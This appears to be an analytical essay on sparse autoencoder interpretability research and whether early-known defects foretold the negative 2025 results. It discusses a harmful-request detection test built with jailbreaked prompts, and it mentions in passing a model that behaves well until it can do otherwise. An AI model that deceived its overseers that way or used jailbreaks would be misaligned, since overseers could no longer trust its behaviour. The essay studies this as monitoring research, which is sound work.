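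Conjecture explained in December 2022 why dead latents stay dead, but nobody explained why they die until February 2024. Loss degradation has no settled name. Shrinkage, the partial explanation in the table, accounts for only a small share of it. Makelov and colleagues measured splitting for a single attribute. Leask and colleagues followed with the fullest comparison of dictionary sizes in February 2025, after the laboratories had released their largest dictionaries.

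The claim that the warning signs were visible assumes that someone had publicly reported the defects before the major investment, and that the people who invested knew about them. It also assumes that a careful reader at the time had reason to count the defects against the method, and not just see them as engineering work to be done. Whether the defects were a sign of the disappointing results to come in 2025 is a separate question.

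### In time for whom?

If the investment dates from April 2024, the first premise is mostly true. By then researchers had described each of the five defects in writing. Several teams had published figures for dead latents and splicing loss. Splitting had a name, and there was a published argument that it was an artefact of training.

The claim is much harder to support if the major investment is dated to October 2023. Only the report of dead latents came well before then, and that report was based on artificial data and treated dead latents as a useful signal. Cunningham and colleagues published their first splicing results a few weeks earlier at most. Splitting and the probable case of absorption first appeared in the paper that Anthropic announced that month. Bricken and colleagues mention preliminary results from larger models in that paper, so they had begun to scale the method before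 outsiders could read about most of the defects.

That delay only partly excuses the laboratories. More than seven months passed between Anthropic's announcement and its first very large dictionary, which is long enough for a team to change its plans. During those months, researchers explained why latents die, traced part of the splicing loss to shrinkage, argued that feature splitting was a fault, and measured how much variance SAEs left unexplained throughout a small model.

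Absorption was not public before any of the possible investment dates except April 2025, unless one unexplained gap in an Arabic-script latent counts as a warning. Chanin and colleagues named and measured it four months after Anthropic's first very large dictionary. They mostly used Gemma Scope's SAEs, so the investment helped to reveal the defect, and nobody could have run the same study in April 2024.

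But finding the mechanism didn't require a large dictionary. The October 2024 demonstration used an SAE with four latents and artificial data, which takes very little computing power. In December 2022 Conjecture's researchers were already training SAEs on artificial data with correlated features. Their language-model results looked very different, and one of several possible reasons they listed was that they hadn't explored different levels of correlation. If they had made one feature occur only with another, they might have found absorption almost two years before it had a name. No one ignored a warning here, because that experiment hadn't been run.

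A reader could also see an instance of the problem without recognising it. On 23 May 2024, two days after Anthropic published its SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet, Burget (2024) pointed out in *Quick Thoughts on Scaling Monosemanticity* that a latent labelled "Rwanda" did not activate on the word "Rwanda". This may have been absorption, but Burget suspected that the label was wrong, which was the natural conclusion when nobody had yet described a general failure of this kind.

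### A list drawn up afterwards

The table lists five defects that still seemed important later, so a list written at the time would have looked different. Researchers published many worries about SAEs in 2023 and early 2024, so anyone who looks back for early reports of these five will find some.

Cost would probably have been near the top of a list of known problems. Conjecture's researchers warned in 2022 that extracting features from the largest models might cost more than training the models. Bricken and colleagues repeated the warning with the example of an MLP layer with 10,000 neurons. An SAE with 100 latents per neuron would have a million latents, each with 10,000 encoder weights and 10,000 decoder weights, for a total of about 20 billion parameters for one layer.

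So far this warning has proved less serious than it sounded. Gemma Scope covered every layer of two models for about 15% of the computing used to train the larger one. But its dictionaries were far too small to hold every feature, and Templeton and colleagues still thought that finding all of a model's features would take much more computing than training the model. Conjecture's warning was based on an estimate of 100,000 features, which Sharkey later regretted publishing because many people had read too much into it.

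Another prominent worry in early 2024, though not one of the five defects, was that SAEs performed poorly on long passages. Samuel Marks tried to reproduce Joseph Bloom's results for GPT-2 small and got a loss of 6.45 with one SAE spliced in, where Bloom had reported less than 3.6. They traced the difference to the length of the text, because Bloom had trained the SAEs on passages of 128 tokens and Marks had tested them on longer ones. Anders and Bloom (2024) confirmed this in *Examining Language Model Performance with Reconstructed Activations using Sparse Autoencoders*, with passages of 1,024 tokens. The SAEs worked well up to about 128 tokens, but beyond that the reconstruction error and the number of active latents rose sharply, especially in the early layers. Anders and Bloom thought that training on longer passages would probably fix the problem.

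The list also omits a warning that seems more serious. According to the title of a forum report from 5 March 2024, SAEs had found only 9 of 180 board-state features in OthelloGPT, a small model trained on games of Othello. In a board game, researchers can list many of the features they expect in advance, so they can count how many are missing. Bricken and colleagues could not get this evidence about coverage from ordinary text.

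Researchers had little or no early warning of some faults they now take seriously. *Sparse but Wrong* reported only in August 2025 that most SAEs have too few active latents. In May 2024, people worried, if anything, that SAEs had too many. Burget contrasted a rule of thumb of 20 to 100 active latents with the upper limit of just under 300 that Anthropic gave for Claude 3 Sonnet. Bloom replied that the right number might be very high and warned against copying the rule without understanding it.

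It is less clear whether poor reproducibility was public beforehand. *Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* found that, with limited compute, SAEs trained from different random starts can learn poorly matching dictionaries even when reconstruction seems to have stopped improving. Conjecture's mismatched dictionaries of December 2022 now look like an early sign of this, but results published in October 2023 gave readers good reason to dismiss them. Bricken and colleagues trained two copies of their language model from different random starts, trained an SAE on each, and matched every latent in one SAE to its closest counterpart in the other. The median correlation between matched latents' activations was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons matched the same way.

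The dates in the table still hold, but the table overstates how clear the warnings were because it omits worries that turned out to be minor. To judge how much weight a published worry deserved, we would need to list all those that researchers raised in 2023 and 2024 and check how many proved to be lasting problems.

### Investors who wrote the reports

Anthropic's researchers knew of several defects from their own work when they published their plan to scale SAEs. The paper released alongside that plan reports dead latents, splicing loss, feature splitting and the Arabic-script gap. In February 2024 the team called the loss of latents during training "a constant struggle", and said it had come to believe that shrinkage was partly responsible for its disappointing splicing results.

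Google DeepMind's team knew just as much about the defects. Neel Nanda, who had encountered the ultralow cluster when replicating Anthropic's work, was later an author of DeepMind's April 2024 paper on Gated SAEs. In a discussion of that paper, one participant questioned the use of deletion as the baseline for loss recovered, a common measure of SAE quality, and guessed that GPT-2 would recover 90% of GPT-4's loss by that standard. A co-author of the paper agreed that the baseline was "pretty sketchy" and said the team used it mainly to allow comparison with Anthropic's earlier work. DeepMind's researchers therefore knew that the measure made SAEs look better than they were, and they promised to publish the underlying losses so that readers could rescale them.

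OpenAI's researchers published the most damaging figure, a performance loss equivalent to cutting GPT-4's training compute by 90%, in the same paper as their largest SAE. In October 2024, Engels and colleagues reviewed earlier work on SAE errors. Their examples included papers by Bricken, Templeton, Gao and their colleagues, who had built some of the largest SAEs.

Researchers elsewhere could read all of these documents before Gemma Scope made SAEs easy to use. It is less clear whether all of Goodfire's investors knew about the defects. Anthropic, one of the investors, had helped discover several of them, but a venture capital firm might well not have read technical notes about latents.

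Absorption is again the exception, because the public evidence suggests the laboratories couldn't have known it was a general problem. The second premise is true of the other defects, but the accusation is less dramatic because the investors had found those defects themselves. If they made a mistake, it was in judging how much their own findings mattered, not in overlooking other people's warnings.

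### Science or engineering?

Anthropic's October 2023 paper gives the best reason to think a careful reader should have counted the defects against the method. Engineers need a way to tell whether a change is an improvement, and Bricken and colleagues had spent a long time looking for one. They hoped the best SAE would be the one that minimised the total information needed to describe the SAE and the data. But an SAE with hundreds of active latents could score better on this measure than a sparser one, and the score did not generally match how interpretable the latents seemed.

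Their section on future work says they were "wandering in the dark" to some extent, because they had no systematic way to know whether they were finding good features. It also predicts that much of mechanistic interpretability will depend on solving "a difficult engineering and scaling problem". These statements don't fit together well, because it is hard to know whether a larger SAE is a better one if nobody can measure success.

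Anthropic's team met this difficulty a few months later, when it trained SAEs with a tanh penalty to reduce shrinkage. These SAEs gave a better combination of sparsity and loss recovered, often by a wide margin, but their latents were much harder to interpret. Many more latents were active very often, some on over 10% of tokens, and the team could not correct this. The February 2024 notes therefore gave readers evidence that an SAE could do better on the field's two main measures and still be less useful.

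Even so, few people at the time concluded that they should stop using SAEs. Sharkey's review of the Conjecture post, written between October 2023 and January 2024, listed four problems that SAEs left unaddressed:

- They probably don't find the features that matter most to the network's own computation, and the ones they find are probably too granular.
- They don't summarise how features interact, which leaves a gap between a list of features and an account of what the model computes.
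- The SAEs in the 2023 papers don't deal satisfactorily with attention heads that have several unrelated functions.
- The L1 penalty makes activations too low.

The first problem on this list is whether SAEs find the right things at all, which more computing power wouldn't settle. Yet Sharkey expected SAEs to remain "a pretty central method" in the field and was working with collaborators on all four problems. The flaw in the L1 penalty was evidently not obvious, since one technically capable reader thanked Sharkey for the point, having believed that the penalty was exactly right for sparse reconstruction.

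The same number could also seem encouraging or worrying. *Attention SAEs Scale to GPT-2 Small*, an interim report from the winter of 2023–24, said that its SAEs "seem good", often recovering more than 80% of the loss, and was optimistic about scaling further. In February 2024 Anders and Bloom wrote that recovering only 80% left a model performing like a much smaller one. Both could be right, because splicing an SAE into an attention layer usually does less damage than splicing one into the residual stream. To interpret the percentage, a reader also needed to know where the SAE had been spliced in.

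Anders and Bloom were unusual in asking directly whether researchers should stop using SAEs. They suggested that the errors might arise because researchers were training SAEs badly or allowing too few active latents, because some of the signal was too dense for an SAE to learn, or because the basic assumptions were wrong. Their tests couldn't decide between these explanations. On 1,000 questions from LAMBADA, a benchmark that asks for the last word of a passage, GPT-2 small answered 26.6% correctly without SAEs. Splicing in SAEs at early layers did little harm, but at late layers it lowered the score appreciably. Anders and Bloom recommended longer training passages and a wider set of benchmarks, which were in effect ways to improve SAEs.

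In an undated comment, a reader of their post called such stress tests urgent because the field was already investing so much in SAEs. The reader was pleased that the SAEs worked well on text like their training data, but thought evidence was growing that they worked badly on anything else. That would be a problem for anyone hoping to use them to catch a model that behaves well until it sees a chance not to. Another commenter objected that a model could behave in an unfamiliar way while its activations remained familiar. They didn't settle the question, but they were arguing about what SAEs could be used for, not just how to train them.

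The response to *Do sparse autoencoders find “true features”?* was more practical. Most commenters accepted Till's argument that the L1 penalty rewards SAEs for combining features. One added that the latents in one of Bloom's SAEs were much less perpendicular to each other than random directions would be. Commenters then discussed repairs, including Till's penalty on similar directions. Comparing every pair of 100,000 latents would be slow, so one participant suggested keeping a list of each latent's nearest neighbours. Another proposed training an SAE in stages, with each new group of latents learning only what the earlier ones had missed. Three weeks later, *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models* called the penalty's possible side effects "bugs", which suggests they could be fixed.

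These readers had some good reasons for treating the defects as repairable. Every new method has published faults, and how much they should discourage people depends partly on the alternatives. One alternative was to build models without superposition, which Conjecture's researchers found increasingly attractive in December 2022. Anthropic's team tried this and decided that it would not work. Bricken and colleagues explain why with a model that has a single on-off neuron and four equally likely contexts, each followed by a different token. If the neuron activates only in the first context, the model predicts that token perfectly but must guess among three tokens the rest of the time, so its average loss is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron activates in two contexts, the model always has to guess between two tokens, and its loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training therefore favours a neuron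 that activates in two contexts, even though the model has no superposition.

The early results also held up against a control. Bricken and colleagues randomly shuffled the weights of their language model and trained an SAE on the shuffled model's activations. Many of the resulting latents responded to single tokens, and the researchers couldn't make much sense of the others. So the readable latents in the real model were not just patterns in the text that any network would have passed on. A reader in 2023 could reasonably have preferred SAEs to the known alternatives, despite their defects. The evidence that neurons are more readable than people thought came only recently.

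By April 2024, Anthropic's team had reduced dead latents to under 1% in its tests, and Gated SAEs had almost eliminated shrinkage. These repairs also made it reasonable to expect that other defects would be fixed in the same way. But researchers could measure whether these two repairs had worked, and they had no such measure for splitting because they disagreed about what the correct latents would be. Splicing loss fits this explanation less well, since researchers had measured it from the start and steadily reduced it, but it was still large in June 2024.

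In a May 2024 post, written once the large dictionaries existed, Burget thought that Anthropic had mostly applied existing techniques to a larger model and that this had worked well, but that "none of the old challenges have gone away". Burget noted that the 34-million-latent SAE had latents for only about 60% of London's boroughs, although Claude could list them all. Many weak activations also seemed unrelated to a latent's label. A much larger dictionary might fill the gaps, but it would be even harder to afford.

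Bloom agreed that the point of the work had been scale. Bloom thought it unproductive to criticise the paper for not solving the hardest problems if that wasn't its aim, and said Anthropic had other teams working on them. Bloom also compared SAEs to gene sequencing, which had needed the Human Genome Project because no single group could afford it alone. The comparison depends on researchers already knowing what they are trying to read. Biologists knew that a genome was a sequence made up of four bases before they paid to sequence one, but SAE researchers had not agreed on what a correct dictionary would contain.

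The third premise is therefore mostly false if it means that a careful reader in early 2024 should have given up on SAEs. Even the people who described the defects most clearly kept working on the method. But such a reader had good reason to doubt Anthropic's statement that the next obstacle was engineering rather than science. Google DeepMind's April 2024 plan, which included both basic research on SAEs and work on scaling them, fitted the public evidence better.

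## Whether the early defects foretold the later negative results

The argument that the field ignored its warnings depends on a fourth premise, that the defects had something to do with what later went wrong. If SAEs disappointed people for other reasons, the early reports were accurate but not much of a warning. For many researchers, the disappointment came from a run of results in early 2025 in which SAEs did worse than much simpler methods on practical tasks.

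### SAEs against simple classifiers

The main alternative was the linear probe, the kind of classifier that Chanin and colleagues used in their spelling test. A probe can use every number in an activation vector, so it may also learn accidental patterns in its training examples. If latents stand for meaningful concepts, a classifier restricted to a few of them should be less prone to this, especially when good training data are scarce. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues tested that idea in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (February 2025).

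They collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline ran on the front page or whether one sentence follows from another. For each task they recorded Gemma 2 9B's activations at the last token of every prompt. To build an SAE probe, they passed these activations through a Gemma Scope SAE, picked the 16 or 128 latents whose average activation differed most between the two classes, and fitted a logistic regression to them. They compared the SAE probes with five standard classifiers trained on the raw activations, including logistic regression. They scored each classifier by its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing scores 0.5.

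Kantamneni and colleagues imitated someone who tries every available method and keeps the one that does best on validation data, with and without SAE probes among the options. With plenty of balanced data, an SAE probe did best on validation data for 14 of the 113 tasks, but adding SAE probes slightly lowered the average test score. The researchers then cut the training set to as few as two examples, or made one class up to 19 times as common as the other. In a direct comparison with logistic regression, they also flipped up to half the training labels. SAE probes brought no meaningful improvement under any of these conditions. On eight tasks whose test prompts differed systematically from the training prompts, SAE probes often did worse than logistic regression.

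In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a similar result for a safety task in *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research*. They tried to detect prompts in which a user wants help with something harmful. They added jailbreaks (text meant to get round a model's refusals) to some harmful requests, and made harmless prompts that looked harmful, for example by asking the model only to count the words in a dangerous request. They used 4,046 prompts for training and another 3,850, from other sources and with different jailbreaks and disguises, to check whether a detector had learned to recognise harmful intent or only surface features of the training data.

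A linear probe scored 0.999 on these unfamiliar prompts. No single SAE latent could fit even the training set. About 20 latents together could, but they did distinctly worse than the linear probe on the unfamiliar prompts, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

The team then gave fundamental SAE research a lower priority, though it kept SAEs as a tool, and speculated that the field was "somewhat over invested in them". Smith and colleagues wrote that their own probing results would not have been enough to change course. Other groups had found that SAEs fell short at steering models and removing knowledge from them, and there were few clear successes to offset these failures. The evidence is a little less independent than it looks, because Rajamanoharan and Nanda co-wrote both the DeepMind update and the paper by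 Kantamneni and colleagues.

### Which defects were to blame?

Kantamneni and colleagues mention feature splitting, absorption and irreducible error only as earlier findings. They knew that reconstructions were imperfect but hoped that the latents would be meaningful enough to outweigh this when training data were poor. Engels, a joint first author, had led the work on dark matter four months earlier, so the team didn't overlook the known defects.

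The researchers examined one failure closely to find its cause. The task was to recognise sentences containing the phrase "living room", and the test prompts were in French. A latent labelled as responding to mentions of living rooms scored 0.99 on the English prompts but 0.64 on the French ones. The researchers translated the phrase into 15 languages and found that the latent responded most strongly to the English and not at all to the French.

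This might be splitting, with a separate latent for each language, or absorption, with a French latent firing in place of a general one. The paper diagnoses neither, and either diagnosis would require evidence that the SAE, or a smaller one, has a general latent for living rooms. The latent may instead represent an English phrase and have too broad a label. Kantamneni and colleagues also tried removing latents that looked irrelevant to a task, but this recovered much less accuracy than was lost when the prompts changed.

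Their comparison of eight SAE designs is a better test of whether the defects were responsible. It covered designs from the October 2023 recipe to Matryoshka SAEs, including Gated SAEs, which nearly eliminate shrinkage, and TopK SAEs. If the defects were making SAE probes worse, designs that reduce them should have produced better probes. Newer designs scored slightly higher, but the difference was small compared with the variation between SAEs and wasn't statistically significant. Dictionary size also made little difference, although splitting and absorption usually get worse as dictionaries grow.

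This doesn't entirely rule out harm from splitting and absorption. A probe that uses 16 latents can recombine a concept that the SAE has spread over several of them, but someone watching a single latent can't. Sparsity did matter, since SAEs with more active latents made better probes. We would expect this if very sparse SAEs discard information that a classifier needs.

Smith and colleagues found direct evidence of such a loss when they trained an ordinary linear probe on the SAE's reconstructions instead of the true activations. This lowered the AUC by less than 0.002 on familiar prompts but by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones. On the unfamiliar prompts, a probe that had ranked a harmful prompt below a harmless one in about one pair in a thousand would now do so in about one in twenty. The splicing results of September 2023 had shown that reconstructions omit information the language model uses,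 and here the same kind of omission made a practical detector less accurate.

Smith and colleagues also cited absorption as a reason to doubt that SAEs find a model's true concepts, but they did not report measuring it for harmful intent. They suggested several other explanations for their result. Latents for the relevant concepts might be missing or muddled. The SAE might represent misleading patterns in the training prompts as cleanly as meaningful ones, so a sparse probe would not favor the meaningful ones. Or harmful intent might not be a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE would do poorly. They guessed that several of these explanations were true.

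The early reports of lost information, which covers both loss degradation and dark matter, did foretell the later negative results. It is plausible that the reports of splitting and absorption did too, but this has not been tested. Neither group that reported negative results blamed dead latents, the defect that had been publicly known the longest.

### Automated scores and random models

A different kind of early sign was that the tests SAEs had passed were too easy. An appendix to *Towards Monosemanticity* contains an example. Besides scoring latents by hand, Bricken and colleagues had Anthropic's Claude read examples of text that activated a latent, write an explanation, and use it to predict the latent's activations on about 60 new snippets. The score was the rank correlation between predicted and true activations. Latents from the SAE trained on the shuffled copy of their language model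 had a higher median score than latents from the SAE trained on the original model.

The researchers traced this to the shuffled model's many single-token latents. An explanation such as "activates on the word *file*" is easy to write, and its predictions are almost always right. The real model's SAE had fewer such latents, and they were less strictly tied to one token. Among the remaining latents, those from the real model scored higher, while those from the shuffled model scored about as badly as neurons.

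The real model did better than the shuffled one on two other tests: human scoring, and a test in which Claude used a latent's explanation to judge which next tokens the latent makes more likely. Median accuracy on the second test was 74% for the real model's latents and 50%, no better than guessing, for the shuffled model's. The appendix is therefore fairly good evidence that the SAE had found something the model learned. It is also good evidence that a high automated score doesn't show this. Later researchers relied on such scores because nobody can read tens of thousands of latents by hand.

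In another appendix, Bricken and colleagues write that deletion, the baseline for loss recovered, may be "an especially bad baseline" and that the percentages are probably too high. They don't raise this objection in the main text. In informal experiments, whose data they didn't publish, they reached similar percentages by training a transformer from scratch with a small MLP. They thus published warnings alongside two of the measures that made SAEs look successful in October 2023.

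In January 2025, Heap, Lawson and colleagues extended the comparison with random models to the Pythia family, up to 6.9 billion parameters. They replaced the trained weights with random numbers that had the same mean and variance, and trained SAEs on the activations at several layers. A Llama model explained 100 latents from each SAE, then used each explanation to judge whether highlighted tokens activated the latent. The scores for random and trained models were often close, especially for the larger models. Scores fell to near chance in a control where a token got a new random input vector each time it appeared, instead of the same one.

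Latents from the random models tended to respond to one or a few tokens at every layer. In the trained models, latents in later layers depended less on particular tokens, as we would expect if those layers represent more abstract things. This difference supports Anthropic's explanation from 2023. But Heap and colleagues say that Anthropic's automated scores separated random and trained models effectively. That was true of the next-token test, while the random model did better on the main score. Since even researchers working on this problem read the earlier result that way, other researchers probably didn't take it as much of a warning.

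The preprint was originally titled *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*. It appeared at ICLR in 2026 as *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, which identifies the metrics as the problem. The new title fits the evidence better. A random network still passes on some of its input's structure, so an SAE that finds single-token latents in one may be describing the network correctly.

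### Counting the features an SAE misses

Comparisons with random models show when a score is too high, but not how much an SAE has missed. Robert Huben, who co-wrote Cunningham and colleagues' 2023 paper, measured what an SAE missed in the March 2024 OthelloGPT test. Supervised probes could read 180 facts about the board, such as whether a given square was empty, from that model's activations. Huben's SAE had latents that accurately tracked only 9 of them.

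Othello may be an unfair test of SAEs, which are designed for features that are usually absent. Every square is always in some state, so dozens of board-state features are active on every move. Heap and colleagues make a similar point about chess, where useful concepts needn't be rare. They also cite a more favourable finding by Karvonen and colleagues, that SAEs extracted considerably more meaningful structure from a trained chess model than from a random one. Even so, Huben's result closely resembles the one DeepMind reported a year later. In both cases a linear probe could find the information easily, but single latents mostly failed to track it.

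Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, measured coverage on artificial data, which can be built to include rare features. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space as features and made each data point by adding about 20 of them at varying strengths. They gave the SAEs the correct dictionary size and L0, and counted a feature as recovered if some latent's direction had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it. When some features were far more common than others, a BatchTopK SAE explained 71% of the variance but recovered only 297 features, or 9%. A JumpReLU SAE recovered 7%. Almost all the recovered features were among the most common. When every feature was equally common, both designs explained 67% of the variance and recovered only 3 of the 3,200 features.

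Conjecture's SAEs recovered nearly all the features in their artificial data in 2022, but that data had only twice as many features as dimensions. Korznikov and colleagues used 32 times as many features as dimensions because that is about the ratio of dictionary size to dimensions in real SAEs. Their experiment needed no language model, so researchers could have found out much earlier that Conjecture's encouraging result depended on an easy case.

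The new case may be too hard, though. By the k² rule that Shi and colleagues review, a linear map would need about 400 dimensions to recover 20 active features, and this data had 100. But the task wasn't impossible, because TopK did well in a revised version of the paper, although the other three designs failed. The 9% figure therefore describes particular designs on one dataset, not the share of a language model's features that SAEs find. Korznikov and colleagues doubt that TopK's success carries over to real models, where it had no similar advantage.

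### How random is a random baseline?

For real activations, Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs with some parts fixed at random values. A frozen decoder keeps its random directions. A soft-frozen decoder can adjust each direction, but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point. A frozen encoder keeps its random detection weights and learns only its thresholds and decoder. If training an SAE discovers a model's features, these restricted versions should do much worse than fully trained SAEs.

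The table gives results for BatchTopK SAEs with about 160 active latents, halfway through Gemma 2 2B. The probing score is the accuracy of the best single latent at recognising a concept, where guessing scores 0.5. The editing score measures whether swapping latent values can change one fact about a subject without changing others. For example, the model should place Paris in Japan but still say that Parisians speak French.

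| SAE | Variance explained | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The abstract's claim that the baselines "match fully-trained SAEs" is based on the best baseline for each measure, and no single baseline matched them on every measure. In the revised version's significance tests, which cover two models and three layers, the fully trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of variance explained, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing.

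The soft-frozen decoder is also not fully random. A cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point lets a direction turn by 37 degrees, enough to reach a similarity of 0.6 with any learned direction at right angles to that starting point. The encoder is trained without restriction. The decoder's automated interpretability score of 0.87, against 0.90 for the trained SAE, is therefore weaker evidence against SAEs than it appears. But when Korznikov and colleagues limited the turn to about 18 degrees, the probing score fell only from 0.66 to 0.64 and the editing score from 0.73 to 0.68, so some of their challenge to SAEs still holds.

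The frozen encoder is the strictest test of whether latents have learned what to detect. Only about 30% of its latents scored above 0.7 for interpretability, so a frozen encoder doesn't reliably produce readable latents. On probing, however, it achieved over 60% of the trained SAE's improvement over guessing. With more than 70,000 latents to choose from, some will track a concept by chance. A researcher who reports that an SAE has a latent for some concept should therefore check how well the best latent in a random dictionary tracks it.

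### What the negative results leave out

A linear probe can only find something that a user has thought to look for and labelled. SAEs need no labels, so their defenders can reply that comparisons with probes don't test their main purpose, which is to discover what nobody expected. Kantamneni and colleagues accept that even a dictionary of the model's true features might help only slightly with probing. Smith and colleagues came to doubt whether a perfect SAE should beat a linear probe on unfamiliar prompts.

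Some evidence suggests that SAEs are useful for discovery. In an early version of DeepMind's test, one of the latents that best separated harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks, which revealed that only the harmless examples contained questions. The team doubted it would have noticed this with linear probes alone. It corrected such differences before the main comparison. This also helped the linear probes, so the published scores understate the SAEs' contribution.

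Kantamneni and colleagues had a similar success with CoLA, a standard set of sentences labelled as grammatical or not. One latent seemed to conflict with the labels, and the sentences it picked out were often ungrammatical. A majority vote of three language models put the share of wrong labels at 25%. On the wrongly labelled sentences, that latent did better than both a probe using 128 latents and ordinary logistic regression. But they later found that logistic regression could also expose the bad labels. In a set of human and AI writing, another latent revealed that the AI texts more often ended in a full stop, but they could reach the same conclusion by running an ordinary probe over a large sample of text and looking at where it was most active.

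SAEs made these discoveries easier, which has practical value, but they weren't necessary. The comparisons may also have been slightly unfair to SAEs. Kantamneni and colleagues used one layer for all 113 tasks, chosen because ordinary probes worked best there. Some concepts may have a clean latent only at another layer, and a poor choice of layer would hurt a method restricted to a few latents more than one that can combine everything in the layer.

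These replies make the negative results less damaging to SAEs, but they also weaken the case that the early defects foretold those results. If even a perfect SAE might have lost, removing the defects might not have changed the outcome.

### Known defects and missing comparisons

The early defects showed that SAEs were imperfect, but whether they were still worth using depended on how they compared with the alternatives, which few people had tested. In February 2025, sixteen months after *Towards Monosemanticity*, Kantamneni and colleagues knew of only two earlier studies in which SAEs had failed to help with a practical task, both from 2024. They listed three in which SAEs had helped, but each was based on a single example, and the quality of the baselines varied.

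Even a direct comparison could mislead if the baseline was weak. In October 2024, Anthropic researchers reported that SAE probes were slightly better than ordinary ones at spotting prompts about biological weapons. For each prompt, they took the highest activation of each latent and of each dimension of the raw activations. That suits latents, which are each meant to represent something on their own, but it works badly on raw dimensions. Kantamneni and colleagues tried the method on 60 of their datasets. SAE probes using it beat probes that read only the last token 19.6% of the time, up from 2.2% without it. When the researchers added a probe that learns which tokens to attend to as another baseline, the figure fell to 8.7%.

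The missing comparisons predicted the negative results of 2025 better than most of the defects did, because those results were about how SAEs compared with other methods. Linear probes were already standard in 2023, and Bricken and colleagues could have trained one on their labels for Arabic script. They compared their latents with single neurons instead. This was reasonable when the aim was to find something more readable than a neuron, but it couldn't show that SAEs were the best way to detect a concept.

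A missing test is a weaker warning in one respect, because it doesn't predict failure. The comparison might have gone well, and in early 2024 many people expected it to. A missing test is a reason to run a small experiment before a large one. The reconstruction losses published in 2023 gave some reason to expect trouble, but only a comparison could show how much they mattered. Huben's test, published a month before the April 2024 date for the major investment, came closest to such a comparison, but it covered only one small model that played a board game.
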